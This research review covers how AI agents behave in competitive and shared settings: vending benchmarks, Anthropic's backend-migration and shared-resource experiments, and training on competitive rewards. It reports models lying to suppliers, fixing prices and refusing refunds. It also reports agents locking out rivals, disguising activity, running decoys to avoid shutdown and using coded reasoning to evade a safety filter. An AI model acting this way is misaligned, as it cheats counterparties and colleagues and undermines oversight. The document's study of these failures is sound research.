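Unlike in the previous round, none of the models colluded when Andon Labs ran four Arena games in September between Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

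All three models still lied to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This rule excludes most honest mistakes but probably misses some lies.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00. The new supplier matched this invented price, which was 26% below the real one. In another run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

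GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to competitors as well as suppliers, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Opus 5.5 did not fix prices as Opus 5 had, but it still invented quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It may have learned to avoid cartels because they are a recognisable offence, without becoming more honest in general. An invented quote is only a small step from ordinary haggling. Customers benefit when sellers compete, but suppliers are still cheated. A company that tested Opus 5.5 only for price fixing would have missed the invented quotes.

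The thirty refusals are also weaker evidence than they sound, because they come from four games, in which none of the three models formed a cartel. They don't show what Opus 5.5 would do in a game with a model that keeps proposing a cartel, as Fable 5 did.

### Does misconduct pay?

The table compares the models' average final balances in solo runs, where a model has the location to itself. The last column covers conduct in both solo runs and the Arena. If cheating were the main route to profit, the models that behaved worst should have earned the most.

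| Model | Solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels, invented quotes, ignored refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined cartels, deceived others |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and competitors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it |
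| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds and collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Joined cartels, deceived others |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Refused collusion, quoted real prices |

The model with the highest balance never lied, and the model with the lowest balance in the table also behaved well. Profit therefore doesn't require misconduct, at least for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But the models differ in so many other ways that the table can't show how much any of them gained or lost by cheating.

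Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but most of its losses had causes other than honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept charging far more than its competitors for a Coke even after sales had stopped.

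Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs turned down its reasoning effort. The company suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so the software had to compress its history more often and the model forgot more. Of its weaknesses, only its poor bargaining might be partly due to honesty. Opus 4.7, which was willing to deceive people, got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

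Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 in solo runs, but giving up cartels can't be the reason, since those runs have no competitors to collude with. The $1,947 difference may not mean much, because each average comes from only six runs and Andon Labs' leaderboard gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5.

Refusing refunds saved little money. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across its six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, or about $109 per game. Sol still finished first, with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned, as a self-interested agent would, that ignoring refund emails would save both money and tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with no clear penalty.

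Some individual lies were profitable, such as the invented soda price and the claim of loyalty that helped win a 40% discount. An honest request might have won part of that discount, but nobody has compared honest and dishonest requests to the same supplier.

Models could also earn much more without cheating. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. While the gap is this large, models can gain more from better purchasing and stocking than from cheating. This may change as they improve, because an agent that already buys and stocks well has fewer honest ways to raise its balance.

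### Were the agents just following instructions?

One objection is that the models did what they were told. The February instruction was to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). An agent could reasonably take that as permission to bluff, as a poker player would.

That wording may no longer apply. In September 2026, the prompt on Andon Labs' benchmark page stated the goal more neutrally, as maximising profits and the bank balance over the year. Differences in results between Opus 4.6 and later models may therefore partly reflect different instructions. The objection still partly applies, because the newer prompt still tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

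Obedience also can't explain why models given the same task in the same games behaved so differently. Fable 5 started cartels, while GPT-5.5 refused to join any and finished with more money. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also seem to have understood that the law limited what they could do for profit, since they identified price fixing as illegal before doing it.

Still, the models might have stopped if someone had told them to. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. The equivalent experiment in the Arena would forbid lying and price agreements in one line of the prompt and leave the scoring unchanged. Like the sales-quota test, it would help show whether the agents misbehaved only because they were unsure of the rules.

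### Did they know it was a simulation?

A second objection is that no real person lost any money, and the models often recognised this. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model lies only to characters it believes are fictional, its behaviour in the Arena may exaggerate how dishonestly it would treat real suppliers.

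The same awareness can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what punishments the designers had programmed into the simulation, and a model that expects to be monitored has a reason to stay honest. The Arena may therefore overstate or understate misconduct, and the direction may differ between models.

The most recent example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Andon Labs tested in November 2026. It had apparently seen the benchmark's research paper in its training data. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model recalled that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. Despite this knowledge, it came twelfth. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

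Fable 5.2 suspected that its trading partners were fake, and it interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. The business was in fact simulated, but real suppliers also go bankrupt and real customers also complain. A model that treats such events as signs of a test could conclude that a real shop is simulated too, and use that to justify not paying a real customer.

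## Agents with incompatible tasks on shared computers

Agents that share a computer sometimes have tasks that cannot all succeed, whereas three vending machines at one location can all make a profit in the same year. In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately gave agents on a shared computer incompatible tasks, in the same series of experiments as its pricing game.

### Three migrations of one backend

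In each episode, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. One agent had to migrate this backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them had any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

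Any one of these instructions would be routine for a coding agent, but together they conflict because the backend can end up in only one of the three languages. Suppose an agent's payoff is 1 if its own version is running at the end and 0 otherwise. If three equally matched agents all fight for the backend, each wins at most a third of the time. If all three stop and wait for a human, each gets 0, but if only two stop, the third gets 1 by carrying on. An agent that cared only about its literal objective would therefore have no reason to stop, although a long enough fight could leave the backend unusable and all three agents with 0.

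The intended objective is narrower than the literal one. Anthropic's example is a person who says "buy me new shoes" without stating a size or budget. Someone who asks for a migration to Go presumably doesn't want the agent to disable a colleague's account to get it done.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. Agents undid each other's work, shut down rival programs, blocked rivals from the machine and disguised their own activity, and their methods became more aggressive during the episode. Some acknowledged that they might be doing harm. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' access. It called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the system unusable for everyone.

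### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four endings. In some, one agent won by force and locked the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. An episode counted as a truce if every agent agreed to a resolution. The rest were unsettled after four hours.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

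In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly. An agent that hands the decision to a human gives up the chance to finish the job itself, so something other than the assigned task must have influenced these choices, perhaps consideration for the other agents or an expectation that a human would disapprove of the fight.

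The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because a run still counted as a truce if an agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and concludes that more capable models are not simply more cooperative, since they can also use force sooner. In a real company, colleagues who were locked out would have lost working time even if they later received an apology.

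Even so, the newer models were much better at ending conflicts. Anthropic attributes the older models' failures to an inability to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In the successful episodes, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not attacking them. If that is right, much of the escalation came from a misunderstanding. But understanding alone cannot resolve the conflict for a purely self-interested agent, because the backend can still use only one language.

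### Choosing a test that one side will win

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They would compare how well the application performed in each language, and the winner would keep the backend.

In one of these episodes, the Rust agent privately reasoned that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off" and called its proposed test "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem fair enough for the other agents to accept but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the test, lost and gave up the backend gracefully.

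Drawing lots would have given each agent a one-in-three chance. A performance test gave Rust a much better chance because the language is known for fast programs. If the agents had compared how easily the owners' programmers could maintain the new code, another language might have won. The Rust agent was therefore still pursuing its assigned task, but by influencing how the language was chosen instead of blocking its rivals. This is much less destructive than a lockout, and performance is a reasonable criterion for choosing a language. It is also harder to object to, because the advantage came from the decision about what to measure, and the other agents could have checked every measurement and found nothing wrong.

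Self-interest explains the Rust agent's proposal better than it explains the losers' response. The Go and TypeScript agents kept the agreement after losing, at the expense of their own tasks, even though they had nothing further to gain from it and, by the payoffs above, would have done better to resume the fight. In the vending-machine Arena, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol broke its $2.15 price agreement immediately.

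*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, points out that under the agreement two of the three users would not have got the migration they asked for. A user may have chosen Go because everyone on the team already knew it, which a performance test does not measure. The price floors in Anthropic's pricing game harmed outsiders, but this agreement could harm the agents' own users, none of whom had agreed to let a test decide.

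### Flooding a queue

Agents can also obstruct one another without trying to. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited amount of traffic, and they had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

As long as an agent loses nothing by sending extra requests, it is sensible for it to send more, whatever the others do. Suppose ten agents send equal numbers of requests and the system picks among them at random. Each gets 10% of the places. An agent that doubles its requests raises its share to 2/11, or about 18%. If all ten double theirs, each is back at 10% and the system receives twice as much traffic. If one agent then returns to its old rate alone, its share falls to about 5%.

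This has the same structure as the shared fishery, with the system's capacity in place of the fish. Agents can congest the system without wishing each other harm or even knowing that the others exist. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns, so the experiment shows a lot of wasted traffic but not how much useful work the congestion prevented.

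Copies of one model are especially likely to crowd a resource because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 of them each created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk to each other, they also all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

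Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

#### Sharing code when the goal is the same

The migration experiment doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the incompatible instructions and how much from sharing a computer. The game-building project is a rough comparison because its agents all had the same goal. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours on one text-based fantasy game, each on its own virtual machine but with a shared store of code.

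Anthropic reports no sabotage in this project, but the agents still interfered with each other's work. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980. Few were accepted, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes were accepted, but the typical agent rarely edited files that another agent had written. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference.

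Sharing a goal therefore didn't make the agents work well together. They became openly hostile when one agent's success meant another's failure, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause.

### A turf war nobody planned

The conflict in the three-way migration was artificial, because the researchers wrote the contradictory instructions and gave the agents the administrator rights that made lockouts possible. *The Agents Called a Truce* describes the set-up as closer to a stress test than to ordinary use, which rarely combines contradictory instructions with administrator rights. Anthropic says a behaviour it observed in real deployment inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the case.

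Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months earlier, describes several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems. A fault in the surrounding software sometimes started them in the same folder, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on how often they could call an outside service. Many shut down other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, for example by running decoy programs. Some wrongly thought that an automatic safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they began to reason in what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

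These agents' tasks were compatible. One agent can solve a mathematics problem without preventing another from doing so, so they could all have succeeded with separate folders and enough access to the service. The episode is therefore more like the job queue than the migration, and it suggests that agents may fight over shared resources even when nobody has given them conflicting goals.

Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare. It found this single case by automatically checking most of its internal traffic, where even the more common kinds of misconduct appeared in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. But most of those outputs presumably came from agents that had no rival on the same machine. It would be more useful to know how often agents clash when they have to share a machine, and the one faulty set-up known to have forced them to share produced many conflicts.

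Agents meant to work separately have also worked together without permission. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews cases from 2026 in which they did so through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose.

### Agents that traded real goods

The best record of ordinary dealings between agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

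The agents represented people with partly opposed interests, but Anthropic reports no sabotage or cartels. The structure of the game may explain much of this. A buyer and seller can both gain from a sale, and if they can't agree, each keeps what they had. An agent in the migration contest had no such fallback. The setting was also friendly, since the volunteers were trading with their own colleagues, and Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive.

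Agents running on a smaller model still tended to get worse prices. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

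The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus run and 11 from the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. But no goods changed hands in the mixed runs, and people might look more closely at prices they had really paid.

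Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to come across as nice. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices, after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices these sellers had set. The market may have been too small to reveal a modest effect, but employees in it gained more from having a better model than from telling their agent to be tougher. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, by contrast, a few lines in the prompt changed prices considerably.

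One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but nobody had told the agent that he didn't need a second one.

### Why there is so little field evidence

Project Deal was a pilot at one company, with volunteers and models from a single developer, and the turf war among the mathematics agents was one incident at the same company. The migration results describe how copies of a Claude model behave once a conflict exists. None of the three provides a rate for the wider world, and nobody has published a count of how often such conflicts arise.

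*Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents with email accounts and their own machines, notes that evidence is limited on which failures occur when agents run continuously and deal with real people and other agents. The study only partly fills that gap because its agents worked on an isolated server.

Most of what the public knows comes from companies that choose to publish it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. These counts depend on how closely each company monitors its agents and how much it reports, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more than others. METR says that many of the descriptions contain very little detail, and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents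 that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

Published incidents also often involve only one agent. In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Each case involved a single instance that did not try to coordinate with others, so the cases provide little evidence about how agents treat one another.

Conflicts between agents may also be harder to detect than misconduct by a single agent. Anderson writes that, as far as he knows, all current monitoring methods examine each agent's activity separately. When a rival locks an agent out, the lost connection can look like an ordinary crash in that agent's log. The mathematics agents had more information than most monitors would, and some still blamed a safety filter.

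## Agents trained or tuned on competitive rewards

Most of the agents that fixed prices or fought over a backend got their objective from a prompt. A prompted agent reasons about its objective, so it can decide that a price floor is illegal or that its rivals should keep their access. Training instead reinforces whatever behavior scored well. If sales pitches with invented details win slightly more customers, training makes invented details more common, even if the prompt forbids them and the model never considers whether to use them.

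### Competing for customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom saw two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one.

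The simpler training method trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning behind it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check claims against the source, and the score did not penalize false claims.

The table gives the results of text feedback on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task. The last two columns show the share of messages flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for unsupported numbers in the other two tasks.

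| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Flagged messages became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts. Populist language in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

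El and Zou's headline figures pair 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The first two pairs combine results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the run with 22.3% more election disinformation gained 2.4 points, not 4.9. The percentages also sound more dramatic because the starting rates were low, so a 14% rise in Llama's misleading pitches means about three more in 1,024.

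GPT-4o did the flagging, and it counted a message as disinformation only if it contained numbers missing from the source. This missed false statements without numbers and flagged true numbers taken from elsewhere. In one case closer to the ordinary meaning of disinformation, a trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. When people checked 20 messages for each of the five kinds of harm, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four kinds and on 16 for encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

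The gain in sales also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices. This shows that the training made pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Again, the models won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Three of the four social media runs produced less disinformation than before training. The evidence that competition encourages exaggerated selling and populist language is therefore stronger than the evidence that it encourages models to invent numbers.

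When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Bargaining for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment with money as the reward, in which a buyer and a seller bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and in some games one side knows both limits. In each round, both name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they never agree, both get nothing.

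Models misled each other even without being trained to do so. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". On a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, agents with private information averaged just above 1, the score for misleading but technically true statements. Their private information did not help them. When only the Sonnet seller knew both sides' price limits, it got 29% of the available gain and the buyer got 70%, largely because the uninformed side opened with more extreme offers and the informed side conceded more.

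Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit from these deals. The trained model bargained better but less honestly. When they trained buyer and seller together, both agents bargained aggressively, the outcome favoured the seller, and total welfare fell below that of the untrained agents. A trade creates the same total gain at any agreed price, so welfare can fall only when the agents fail to reach deals that would have profited both.

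### Instructions tuned for profit

A company can also optimise an agent without changing the model, by letting software rewrite the agent's instructions after each trial. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, did this with two GPT-5.2 sellers that already charged more than the competitive price before any tuning. The sellers competed in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Another language model then read the records and revised the sellers' shared instructions, and the cycle ran three times. Tian told this model to write only general strategy, without specific prices, and not to pass secret information through the instructions.

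The final instructions advised sellers to consider their price relative to the rival's, avoid ties, avoid being the most expensive and stop experimenting after a couple of weak results. An earlier version told them to "ratchet" their prices upward when competitors did. With this advice, prices became steadier and the two sellers shared profits more evenly. The pattern also appeared in four new markets with different demand.

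Tuning did not significantly change total profit. Each seller came closer to its own share of the monopoly profit, but the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.03 for the third round of tuning compared with the start). The tuning therefore made existing collusion more stable.

The set-up also favoured coordination because both rivals received the same instructions, which were optimised for their combined profit. Real competitors would more likely tune their instructions separately, each for its own profit, and one might discover that undercutting is profitable. Tian's result applies most directly to rival firms that buy their pricing agent from the same supplier. Investigators can at least read tuned instructions, although advice to follow a competitor's price upward looks much like ordinary business sense.

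### A shared reward and a lazy partner

Giving agents a common reward removes the conflict between their payoffs, but training can still leave one of them doing almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. In this system, two agents solve mathematics problems together by taking turns. One plans and monitors, and the other carries out the steps. Both are the same model with different prompts. The only reward is for the final answer, and it applies equally to every turn.

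Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by hiding one step from the model and checking how much its prediction of the next step changed. Both agents contributed before training, but during training the second agent's influence fell almost to zero, and that agent often returned a blank or copied the plan. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the balance between their contributions.

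The researchers trace part of the problem to one term in the training formula, which divides by the number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. In simplified form:

push on each turn = (how much better than average the final answer was) ÷ (number of turns)

Suppose two conversations begin the same way and both reach the correct answer, each scoring +1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Training reinforces each turn of the short conversation with weight 1/2 and each turn of the long one with weight 1/4. Among successful attempts, the formula therefore unintentionally penalises longer conversations, which favours agents that contribute nothing because they tend to shorten the conversation.

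Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that failures are discouraged more strongly in short conversations than in long ones, although they say that short conversations have the advantage when the answer is wrong too. With a score of −1, the push away from each turn is 1/2 in the short conversation and 1/4 in the long one. The bias towards laziness should therefore be strongest on problems that the pair usually solves.

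The correction removes the division, rewards steps that influence what follows, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests for two model sizes.

| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single trained agent | 55.1 | 58.1 |
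| Pair with the correction | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Without the correction, a company would have done better to train one agent. The corrected smaller pair scored 52.3 on a set of olympiad problems. Restoring the division lowered this to 47.9, and dropping the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3, so both changes seem to matter. Rewarding influence also creates a new literal objective, since an agent can influence its partner by distracting it, but the higher scores suggest this was not a serious problem here.

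### Training on an explicit utility function

In the experiments so far, the trainers chose a score and then observed what behaviour it produced. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started from the preferences they wanted. They wrote down two utility functions, formulas for how much an agent values an outcome. Let U(x, y) be the agent's expected payoff when it plays strategy x and expects the other player to play y. The two functions are:

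self-interested: U(x, y)

universalising: (1 − κ) × U(x, y) + κ × U(x, x)

The second term of the universalising function is the agent's own payoff if the other player acted the same way. It represents Kant's idea of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. The function does not include the other player's payoff, so it is not altruistic. The weight κ was 0.5.

In the game with two coders on one codebase, quick work earns an agent 2 more than careful work, whatever its partner does. But when both agents work the same way, careful work earns each of them 6 and quick work earns each 4. The universalising agent therefore works carefully if 2κ > 2(1 − κ), which simplifies to κ > 0.5, and is indifferent at κ = 0.5.

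Lu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on each function. Each copy learned from 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, with the best answer calculated from the function's formula. The copies therefore learned by imitating correct answers rather than by trial and error with a reward. Lu and colleagues then tested them in similar games and in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

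| Behaviour | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested | Universalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after the other cooperates | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after the other defects | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Price with a prompt stressing long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Price with a prompt mentioning undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The clearest change is in the second row, where the self-interested model always exploited a cooperative partner. The universalising model usually didn't, with one main exception. In that game, mutual cooperation paid 45 each, while exploiting a cooperator paid 90 and being exploited paid 10. Players were equally likely to move first or second, so if everyone cooperated when moving first and exploited when moving second, they would average 50, more than they would get from mutual cooperation. The universalising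 model cooperated as second mover only 32% of the time in that game. Merely describing the two sets of preferences in GPT-4o's prompt did not make it respond to the payoffs this way.

However, the self-interested model did not consistently act in its own interest. In the same game, it always cooperated when moving first, even though its stated beliefs about the other player implied an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the best move.

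The universalising models charged less than the self-interested ones with both prompts, which is harder to explain. A seller that asks what would happen if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, because both earn the most at the monopoly price. By the demand formula, two sellers that maximised the universalising function would settle at about 1.71 in a single round, compared with 1.47 for self-interested sellers. Lu and colleagues describe prices below the competitive level as consistent with Kantian preferences. That would make sense if the function they trained on took buyers into account, but it doesn't. The model may have picked up a general idea of fairness instead of the formula. There were also only three runs per condition, so the lower prices are weak evidence that moral training prevents collusion.

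### Was the reward the cause?

El and Zou compared each trained model with the same model before training. This rules out differences between models as an explanation, but not side effects of the training itself. A model that trains on its own writing might become bolder or more detailed whichever messages the trainer selects. El and Zou could have tested for this by repeating the training with a randomly chosen message from each pair in place of the winner. If false claims had increased just as much, competition would not have been the cause. Each training run took only an hour or two on one processor, so this control would have needed little computing time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used the untrained model as their main comparison.

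Two of the other studies come closer to isolating the cause. Zhang and colleagues changed one part of their formula at a time, but they reported each part's effect on accuracy, not on laziness itself. Lu and colleagues trained the same model on two objectives with equal numbers of examples, so the difference between the resulting models is good evidence that the objective matters. Neither these studies nor Tian's needed a model to judge honesty, because their results were answers, choices and prices.

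The findings about deception depend on language models acting as judges. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used GPT-5.2, then had another company's model re-rate 11,760 negotiations. The two judges ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order (correlation 0.98) but gave different absolute scores. The finding that training reduced honesty is therefore more reliable than any particular honesty score.

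A judge can also mistake an error for a lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deals with this by first asking a customer-service model a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. The test continues only if the model answers correctly, and then gives it a business reason to deny the refund. GPT-5.1 judges the conversation and must quote the exact false claim.

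The researchers also used this test to train models with different rewards. Training for honesty significantly reduced lying, but none of the rewards that favoured the business increased it by more than chance could explain. One possible reason for the difference from El and Zou's results is that these simulated customers could look up the company's policy, whereas El and Zou's audience had nothing to check a message against.

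Lying more does not always help an agent win. *Evolving Deception* (2026) measured how often models lied in competitive bidding. When the best-performing non-reasoning models had explicit permission to deceive, this measure rose from 0.36 to 0.62, but their win rate fell from 80% to 66%. A reward for winning would therefore not have favoured the extra lies.

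## How payments, penalties and contracts change an equilibrium

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules under which self-interested agents would produce it. A simple test case is the game between the two agents on one codebase, in which quick work raises an agent's payoff by 2, whatever its partner does, and lowers its partner's payoff by 4.

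### Charges and bonuses

Suppose the company that owns the codebase deducts a charge, t, from an agent's payoff whenever it works quickly.

| | B works carefully | B works quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **A works carefully** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 − t |
| **A works quickly** | 8 − t, 2 | 4 − t, 4 − t |

A earns 6 from careful work and 8 − t from quick work if its partner is careful, or 2 and 4 − t if its partner is quick. Careful work is better in both cases if the charge t is above 2, so it becomes the dominant strategy and both agents earn 6. Neither pays the charge, because neither works quickly. A bonus above 2 for careful work would have the same effect on their choices, but the company would have to pay it to both agents in every round.

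A charge of 2.10 would be enough here, but setting it at 4, the harm to the partner, works better when the value of quick work varies. In some weeks, quick work may be worth more than usual, perhaps because a customer is waiting for a fix. If the agent gains 3 from it, the harm is still greater than the gain, but a charge of 2.10 would not prevent it. If the agent gains 5, the two agents together are better off with the quick fix, but a charge of 10 would prevent it. With a charge of 4, the agent works quickly only when its gain exceeds the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive the same rule for fines in general. To apply it, the company needs to know the harm but not the agent's gain.

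Like any stated payoff, a charge only affects a language model that responds to it.

### When some quick work goes unnoticed

If the company detects quick work with probability p, the expected charge is p × t, which must exceed 2. A charge of 4 then works only if p is above 0.5. If the company catches one case in ten, the charge must be above 20. To make the agent bear the full harm on average, the company divides the harm by the probability of detection, which gives a charge of 4/p. Polinsky and Shavell trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

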